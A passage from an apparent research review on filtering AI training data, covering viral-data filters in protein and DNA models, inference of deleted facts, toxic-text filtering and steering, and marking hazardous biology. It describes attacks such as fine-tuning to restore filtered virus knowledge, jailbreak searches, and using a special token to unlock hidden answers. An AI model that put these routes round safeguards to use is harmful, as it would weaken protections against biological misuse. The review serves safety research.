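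The result also seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Differences in the amount of training data may explain part of this conflict. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, but Rathi and Radford's larger models trained on more text, so any given amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of their original training.

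The attacker's data probably matters at least as much, but the experiment didn't vary its quality or account for the effort of finding it. The protein attack used everything the all-virus filter had removed, already sorted and closely matched to the test. Assuming an attacker has such data is realistic for proteins, because most viral sequences are public, but much less so for weapons-related text, which an attacker may struggle to collect.

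It's harder to say how much recovery depends on structure that viral and other proteins share. All proteins obey the same physics, so a model that has learned from millions of them may need only a little viral data to adapt. Several of the study's results bear on this:

- Filtering hurt predictions of a mutation's effect on viral fitness more than predictions of its effect on a protein's stability. The researchers read this as a sign that some knowledge transfers from non-viral proteins better than the rest.
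- Leaving retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data didn't make performance on the other viruses noticeably more expensive to restore. The cheap recovery therefore didn't depend on the family that had lost the most.
- Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its gap in viral mutation effects, measured against the original unfiltered model.

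The last figure partly reflects the model learning the general task of ranking mutations. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, and the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. On a separate collection of viral measurements, training on non-viral data closed 33% of the original gap instead of 63%. The permitted data therefore restored some of the missing ability, but most of the disadvantage relative to an equally trained model remained.

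None of these tests isolates how much the model's general knowledge of proteins speeds up relearning. One way to measure this would be to train a model from scratch on the same viral proteins and see how much worse it performs.

### Evo 2, and the model nobody trained

Developers have already relied on this kind of filter in a much larger model, Evo 2, which learns from DNA one letter at a time. Its biggest version has 40 billion weights. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded kind of genome poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. In *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026), the Arc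 Institute, which led the project, adds that the model's attempts at pathogenic viral proteins were "effectively random". It also expects more capable models to need further safety work.

The weights are public, and two groups have tried to fine-tune the missing ability back into the 7-billion-weight version. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. Its median perplexity on 12 other viral genomes fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Both figures are close to 4, the perplexity of guessing blindly among DNA's four letters. A control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models wasn't statistically significant.

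The fine-tuned model had never trained on the Covid virus, but it also recognised mutations that help the virus evade antibodies slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 where chance is 0.5. A tool built for the purpose scored 0.8, so someone with bad intentions would do better with that tool, at least for this task.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, got a larger effect with more data. About 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions and measured mutation effects in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. They also reached 0.159 without fine-tuning by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. They concluded that the model had some of the knowledge despite the filter, but I put less weight on this result than they do.

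Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, scored about two-thirds as high with the same method, so the classifier's training examples probably account for much of the 0.159. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and don't think anyone could readily exploit them.

Neither group could determine what share of the lost ability had come back, because nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 without the virus exclusion. Wei and colleagues compared their result with the original ESM-2, which did train on viral proteins, but ESM-2 is a different kind of model with different training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite this missing baseline as a reason for their own experiment. Their influenza result shows that a model can be poor at a virus with or without a filter, so Evo 2's weakness on human viruses isn't enough by itself to show what the exclusion achieved.

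### Controlling the data instead

If anyone with the right sequences can refill the gap, a developer might try to keep those sequences scarce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar approach, restricting access to a narrow set of newly created pathogen data while leaving most biological data open.

Such controls would work only if models can't learn about a restricted virus from its unrestricted relatives, and the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, the 650-million-weight model got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that it had needed data from those families to perform well on them. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 quickly improved it on a closely related held-out species, but helped much less on a more distant group within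 the same family. In one of their two tests at that distance, fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

A restriction would therefore have to cover close relatives as well as the virus. It would also come too late for the sequences in these experiments, which were already public.

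## Facts inferred from scattered hints after the explicit statement is gone

The protein models learned a little about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms. A text model may likewise infer a deleted fact from several individually harmless documents, which a filter that checks documents one at a time would generally keep.

### Three distances on a map

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to know that a company's secret warehouse, Site 9, is in the town of Dunmore. The developer deletes every document that connects the two, but three delivery notes remain:

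- Site 9 is 13 km from Ashby.
- Site 9 is 15 km from Barton, which is 14 km due east of Ashby.
- Site 9 is 5 km from Colby, which is 12 km due north of Ashby.

The first note alone puts the warehouse anywhere on a circle around Ashby. If Ashby is at the origin of the map, with *x* measured east and *y* measured north, the first two notes give

*x*² + *y*² = 169 and (*x* − 14)² + *y*² = 225.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 196 − 28*x* = 56, so *x* = 5 and *y* is either 12 or −12. The warehouse is therefore 5 km east of Ashby and 12 km either north or south. The northern point is 5 km from Colby and the southern one is about 24.5 km away, so the third note rules out one of them. Any ordinary map shows that the town at the remaining point is Dunmore.

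None of the notes mentions Dunmore, and each is harmless by itself. Deleting one of the three notes would leave two possible places, but a real corpus might contain hundreds of such notes. Deleting the map would prevent the inference, but the model needs the map for everything else it should know about the area.

### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a fact from hints scattered across separate training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no training example linked a label to its city's name.

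The researchers compared each place only with known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't locate it from nearby cities. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so the numbers wouldn't match any the model had memorised. Each place had about 5,000 training examples, covering 500 known cities.

GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a label stood for. It could also use what it had inferred to pick a typical local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries. It gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts contained no distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did much better.

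Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when the steps don't appear in the model's context. The city experiment is an inductive case, in which the model infers something from many training examples. Treutlein and colleagues tried four other inductive tasks.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
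|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | The answers of 22 out of 24 models showed whether they had trained on a 70% or an 80% coin |
| Functions | A number and the function's output | The function | Gave the correct definition a probability of 43%, against a baseline of 3% |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
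| Parity | Whether sums of unknown 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each unknown value | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

The evidence for a fact can be spread across many examples. In the coin task, telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples is enough to identify the coin.

The researchers also put the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With up to 200 examples and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity, and worse than the fine-tuned models on the other two tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the answers during training, rather than by recalling and combining examples when asked. The comparison favors fine-tuning, though, because it used far more examples and the researchers had chosen the tasks to show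 what it could do.

### How far the city result carries over to filtering

The ability was unreliable, especially in the weaker model and on complicated structures. GPT-3.5 could define functions as unusual as *x* + 883, but struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks given to both models. On three of those, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage didn't come just from fitting the data more closely.

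The cities were also easy to infer. *Connecting the Dots* used famous ones because a model trained on distances to Ankara would answer Istanbul, even when the distances included nearby Turkish cities. Every prompt also said that the labels were codes for real cities, which indicated what kind of answer to give.

Most importantly, the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A developer who filters out virology removes the knowledge itself, so the model would have to infer facts about things it has barely encountered. The function tasks come a little closer to this, since few documents can have discussed *x* + 883, but adding a constant is still a familiar operation.

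A developer can also search for a label. Someone who knew that "City 50337" mattered could remove the distances by deleting every document that mentioned it. The mixture task had no labels and was much harder for the models. Hints about a scientific fact would probably fall between these two cases, since they would have no single label but would share a good deal of vocabulary.

Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to infer facts from scattered hints in situations that matter for safety. They were unsure whether pretraining would make this harder or easier, since pretraining data contains many irrelevant documents but is more varied than their fine-tuning data.

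### Combining facts when the question arrives

A model could also learn the premises during training and combine them only when asked. The usual test is a two-hop question, where the model needs one fact to find the next. Evans's example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?"

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts. One training example stated who a character was married to, and a separate one stated the city where the spouse was born. When asked where the character's spouse was born, the models usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall both facts perfectly.

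The same study found exceptions to this, which makes it less reassuring for filtering. The models could answer immediately when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when one came from pretraining. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. This fits the city experiment, where the model inferred the location in fine-tuning but knew the local food from pretraining. The premises a filter leaves behind would all come from pretraining, so the failures with invented facts probably understate the risk.

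Newer models are much better at this. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested whether models could answer questions without written reasoning, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

| | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

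The scores for the two newer models come from prompts padded with the numbers from 1 to 300, which seems to let a model do extra computation. Without the padding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong but couldn't switch off that model's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. No model did much better than chance on questions that chained four facts.

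A model would probably have to write out any chain of reasoning long enough to reconstruct a piece of laboratory science, which supports Rathi and Radford's point about monitoring. But a model that can write out its reasoning can take far more than three steps. Zhang's (2026) report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes how an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress, although the AI drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

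That qualification matters less for filtering than for the philosophy of science, because the AI still used ideas from existing documents to reach a refutation that none of them contained. Mathematics is the most favourable case for this kind of inference, since a theorem follows from its premises by logic alone. Knowing how a particular mutation changes a virus may require a measurement, and if the filter has removed every report of that measurement, reasoning might narrow the possibilities without settling the answer.

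### Models that stop at 1900 or 1930

Some researchers now train models from scratch only on text written before a certain date. This works like a filter that removes all later knowledge but keeps the evidence that led to it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest such models, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events.

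*Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. It also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

Early attempts to get models to infer facts missing from their training text have mostly failed. Zhang, relaying a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. Its developer gave it descriptions of physical effects already observable at the time. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually just imitated the scientific prose of its period.

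Before taking a correct answer as evidence that a model inferred a filtered fact, an experimenter has to rule out that the filter missed a document stating it. Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, and its developers found misdated documents and digitisation errors in the historical material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and treats correct answers about events after a model's cut-off as a sign that later text got into the training data.

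Mullainathan and colleagues avoided leakage by using simulated data. According to Zhang, they gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would derive the law of gravity. The model came up with a different, incorrect law for each system. So a model can fail to find a simple law even when evidence for it appears throughout the training data.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, or forming a new explanation when observations are scarce. "Structurally" seems too strong given these experiments. Talkie trained on less than half as much text as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and failures at that scale are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do with the same evidence. Rebuilding a filtered fact also may not require a major scientific insight. Treutlein and colleagues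 worry about hints in sources such as standard laboratory protocols, where the missing step might follow from ordinary technical knowledge.

### Nobody has shown this with filtered science

No published experiment appears to show a language model reconstructing scientific knowledge that was filtered out of its pretraining data. The filtering experiments suggest that small models, at least, do not reconstruct such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance when they couldn't see the answer choices, despite training on more than 90% of the original documents. Rathi and Radford's filtered models attributed botulism to social media.

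Neither test gave a strong model time to reason from what it still knew. It may also have helped that O'Brien and colleagues' filter was crude, since it deleted so much harmless text that it probably removed many hints along with the explicit statements. A more precise filter would keep more of the harmless text and therefore more of the hints.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a related experiment, but as a test of scientific creativity. Researchers would remove a result and everything that directly supports it from a model, then ask the model to derive the result again. A developer could measure the risk from hints by comparing that model with one from which only the result was removed.

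*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines a fact as deeply unlearned only if no chain of logical rules leads to it from the facts that remain after unlearning. Suppose the target is that Ben is Anna's father. If the model retains the facts that Clara is Anna's mother and that Ben is Clara's husband, the target can still be deduced from them, so unlearning has to remove one of those facts as well.

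*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that two common unlearning benchmarks don't check whether a model can infer the target fact from related knowledge. It describes the task as tracing a fact back to the facts that support it and deciding which of those to remove. This is manageable for a family tree, but a scientific fact may have dozens of supporting facts, many of which students and doctors will need to know.

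### Why an arbitrary trigger is different

The rest of the training data contains no hints about a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, so once the planted documents are removed, even a much stronger model has nothing to infer it from.

This doesn't protect against backdoors that have some meaning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in general as if it were living in that century. An attacker might be able to imply an unwanted behaviour in the same way, through documents that never describe it. Those documents would be as hard to identify individually as the delivery notes about Site 9.

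## Toxic text: removing it can make a model harder to control

Filters for virology or medicine target knowledge, but a filter for toxic text targets the tendency to write insults, threats and hateful remarks. A model needs no specialist knowledge to write these and can learn most of the words from harmless text. The target is also hard to define. A model learns different things from a slur in a threat than from the same slur quoted in a court report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether data is harmful depends on its context.

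Filtering can make a model's writing less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimated which training tokens contributed most to toxic output and suppressed their effect during training, which cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, made the resulting model significantly less biased. Removing the same number of harmless sentences didn't reduce bias as much.

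The drawback appears later, when developers turn the base model into an assistant. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it. Later researchers asked whether being worse at recognising toxicity also makes a model harder to train to avoid it.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

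Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. The training data combined C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people write. Across the versions, the share of 4chan rose from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

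They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. The researchers chose the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text and shifted their activity in the harmless direction. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

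The table compares the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 10% 4chan data. An automatic tool rates toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment has done some damage.

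| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
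| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on clean text without treatment, but less toxic under each treatment.

Some of these gaps overstate the benefit, because the same steering strength damaged the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which gave about the same loss. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but about level on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is stronger, since toxicity fell much further on both tests with almost no extra loss. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the 4chan text.

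Steering worked best with 10% 4chan data. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Strong steering cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% in the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% in the 4chan model. The difference between the two steered models is 15 out of 200 requests, which could be chance.

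The experiment compared an unusually clean corpus with a deliberately toxic one, which was also larger. It's good evidence that some toxic text can help later training, but a developer who filters ordinary web text less thoroughly may lose much less of that benefit.

### Why rare text may be harder to act on

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that a model represents many features of text as directions in its internal activity. The model has more features than independent directions, so some of the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for informal speech, for example, steering the model away from insults will also make its writing more formal.

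They measure this overlap as follows. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

*E*<sub>i</sub> = the largest |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>| over all other features *j*.

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

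The researchers trained a tiny model with 4 dimensions on 12 kinds of artificial sequence, for which this minimum is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. When the researchers made some sequences rare, the features for those sequences overlapped more with the rest, and adding examples reduced the overlap. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text may have no distinct direction for toxicity, which leaves later training with less to act on.

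The evidence from the larger models is less direct. For each attention head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the head's activity. On average, the classifiers were between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads.

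This shows that toxic text became easier to recognise, but it doesn't directly show that toxicity overlaps less with other features. Less overlap should also make steering less harmful to the model's other abilities, yet strong steering harmed the 4chan model more. This may be because the same steering setting shifts a model more when it separates toxic and harmless text more widely.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

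Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a broader range of harmful text, including fraud, violence and hacking as well as abuse. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the data. They then gave all the models safety training, after which even the one with standard pretraining refused nearly every harmful request. Fine-tuning the models on harmless school maths problems later removed many of the refusals.

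| Pretraining data | Success rate of harmful requests after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus labels on harmful text | 8.4% |

Filtering alone left the model slightly easier to misuse. The rewritten text kept the facts but added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into requests that an assistant declines, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong.

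They labeled harmful passages by inserting a special token at random positions. The trained model generates several continuations at once, and the system discards the half in which this token is most likely to come next. This uses what the model learned about harmful text to avoid producing it. Adding the labels only during fine-tuning worked far less well, with a success rate of about 30%.

The five-point rise from filtering is modest compared with the improvements further down the table. Those improvements suggest that developers can do something more useful with harmful pages than delete them. They don't show that exposure to harmful text is enough by itself, because most of the added material explicitly teaches the model to refuse or explains why something is wrong.

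Rewriting toxic text doesn't always work better than deleting it, though. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a rewritten corpus made models substantially less toxic with little downside. But in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias much less than deleting them did, possibly because the model that rewrote them added its own biases.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, complicates the explanation based on distinct representations. The researchers trained models on safe text first and added the rewritten text and refusals at different points. Before any fine-tuning, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Those given the added material from the start had the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text. But with ordinary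 text generation, the safest base models were those given it after 20% or 60% of training. Adding it from the start was best only when the system used the labels to choose between continuations. So a clear internal distinction helps most when the system uses it.

Filtering may also have reduced the models' knowledge. On a trivia test, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for the one that received the rewritten material from the start, although their averages across seven tests were close.

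### Precise knowledge and broad propensities

These results seem to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering out weapons-related biology. Maini and colleagues argue that a model has to learn about harmful behaviour to avoid it properly, but this doesn't explain why filtering out biology caused no such problems. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit the argument to propensities, which fits their view that filtering suits precise facts. Being abusive, or trying to comply with a harmful request, mainly requires responding in a certain style. The same reasoning would apply to assistant habits such as validating a user's feelings.

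To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' chat models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, along with versions that had extra defences. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, which had failed early against fine-tuning in the biology experiment, protected these models well. These results support the hypothesis, but they come from a single pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

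Other research suggests that filtering can shift a propensity without eliminating it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removing discussion of AI from the training text made models less likely to choose misaligned actions. Adding synthetic text about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the corpus, helped far more. Similarly, in *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe images after training on sets from which every image flagged as unsafe had been removed. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to combine harmless elements into something unsafe. Fine-tuning on only safe images then made the problem worse.

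Toxicity also seems harder to locate inside a trained model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from using an unlearning method similar to RMU on toxicity, and concludes that the unlearning had to target several layers at once.

Filtering made later control easier in the medical experiment, where models trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity results. A model trained without medical text can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but a model trained on polite text has still seen nearly all the words in an insult, so it has to judge how they are used.

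This would also explain why document filtering made medical refusals worse. It left many medical words in the corpus, so unfamiliar words were a less reliable signal. But Rathi and Radford didn't train models on text filtered for toxicity, so their explanation rests on comparing quite different experiments.

The explanation also implies a problem for dual-use science. A developer may want a model to help with vaccines but refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous. Both kinds of question use much the same vocabulary, so the model has to make a fine distinction, as it does with toxicity, and it may need to know the subject well to do so.

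### Marking hazardous sentences in place

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose keeping hazardous text and marking it. Their method, Token Inoculation, adapts an earlier technique called inoculation prompting, in which a developer trains a model to misbehave when told to, so that it won't do so without the instruction. A special token takes the place of the instruction. The method has four steps:

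1. Score each sentence in a set of biology papers by whether it more closely resembles text about manipulating organisms in a laboratory or text about patients and public health.
2. Put the token before every sentence with a score above a threshold, and continue pretraining an existing model on the marked papers.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions correctly after the token, and to refuse some of the same questions without it.
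4. Offer the model to the public without the token, so that it refuses by default.

The researchers used 5,000 papers from the WMDP collection and marked 40.5% of the sentences in them. The fine-tuning data included 2,000 hazardous questions with answers, 500 with refusals, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. The harmless knowledge score is an average over the biology, virology and non-science parts of MMLU.

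| Method | WMDP-Bio | Harmless knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Token Inoculation kept 93% of the harmless score, while refusal training alone made the model refuse many harmless questions. Results were weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, where the WMDP-Bio score fell from 71.8% to 30.2% and harmless knowledge fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

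The model scores 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because refusals count as wrong answers. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model knows less than a filtered model that scores near chance.

When Lee and colleagues removed the answer choices and had the 14-billion-weight model write its own answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. Language-model judges found potentially usable details in 6.9% of its responses, compared with 45.0% for the original model and 13.8% for RMU. But it also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. The share of these it answered correctly fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, so most of the refusals probably replaced wrong answers, though a virologist would still find them frustrating.

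The marks are rough. In one article about the Epstein–Barr virus, the scoring marked 7 of 18 sentences, including one that only lists the immune cells that control the infection.

Lee and colleagues argue that their method is better than filtering, which permanently removes text with legitimate uses and requires retraining whenever the definition of a hazard changes. However, they compared it only with unlearning and refusal methods, so their results don't show how a filtered model would have performed. Their method also requires marking the text and training again when the definition changes, although continued pretraining on a few thousand papers takes far less compute than starting over.

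Their strongest evidence for keeping the knowledge is an experiment that varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. The claim that a model needs to know what it should avoid may therefore apply to precise knowledge as well as toxicity, at least when the aim is to refuse selectively.

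### One token brings the knowledge back

The obvious objection is that the knowledge stays in the weights and the special token unlocks it. When Lee and colleagues put the token at the start of the model's answer, the WMDP-Bio score returned to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's.

A company that runs its own model can keep that password secret. The token unlocks the answers only when it is placed at the start of the model's response, which the company controls, so a user can't unlock them by typing it into a question. When the researchers tried typing it into questions for the 14-billion-weight model, the model refused slightly more often. A company could also insert the token for vetted scientists.

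Anyone who holds the weights can put the token wherever they like. They don't need to collect papers or fine-tune the model, as they would with a filtered one. Lee and colleagues exclude this kind of attacker from their tests and say that an open-weight model would need other defences as well.

A model trained with Token Inoculation still knows the answers and has only learned when to give them, so the method in effect turns a problem of knowledge into one of propensity. That makes Maini and colleagues' maths test relevant even to companies that keep their weights private, because many let customers fine-tune their models. In that test, the effect of labels survived harmless fine-tuning much better when the labels had been part of pretraining. Lee and colleagues likewise found that marking the papers mattered, since the WMDP-Bio score fell to 17.9% with the papers marked but only to 36.9%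 with the token in the fine-tuning data alone. However, they start with models that have already finished pretraining and have yet to test marking the whole corpus from the start.

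## Assistant habits and inherited traits: removing the obvious examples changes little

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a language model many of its habits as an assistant, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. These habits are propensities, unlike the knowledge it learns in pretraining. Two studies from mid-2026 found that removing the obvious examples from the training data usually changed little, even though SFT datasets are small and some of the habits come with recognisable phrases.

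In June, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which covers three traits of Gemini models. In July, Rosser and Lee published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which covers an open model. Engels and Nanda supervised Rosser and Lee's project, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

SFT can affect safety as well as style. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds of version scored about the same on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks, even though the production versions had further training, such as reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models. One reader suggested that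 Google's reinforcement learning may do little for safety.

### Seven habits in a reduced training run

Rosser and Lee studied OLMo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data. Between pretraining and SFT, its developers "midtrained" it on 100 billion tokens, with a focus on maths, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. Rosser and Lee took the midtrained model and ran SFT on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the full dataset. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition had a rank of 64, which limits how complex the change can be.

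They then looked for behaviours that were more common after SFT than before it, and settled on seven:

- using bold text and other structured formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning liberal on political questions;
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions;
- validating the user's feelings;
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere.

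They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

### Four ways to look for the responsible examples

The most direct form of training data attribution is to retrain the model without each example in turn, which would take 25,000 training runs here. Rosser and Lee tried four families of methods that need less compute.

The most mathematical uses influence functions. Let *f* measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour, for instance through the probability it gives to responses that display it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula for how fast *f* would change if training gave an example *z* slightly more weight:

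influence of *z* = −∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

*θ* is the model's weights, and *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the model's loss on the example *z*. ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. An example has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so Rosser and Lee approximated it with a method called EK-FAC.

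They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed a habit and others that strongly avoided it, and the probe learned a direction *w*, scaled to length 1, that separated the two. Each training document *x* then got the score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's average internal activity on the document and *μ* is the average over all the training documents.

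Another family of methods also used internal activity, but measured how SFT had changed it. A training document scored highly if SFT had shifted the model's activity on it in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the habit.

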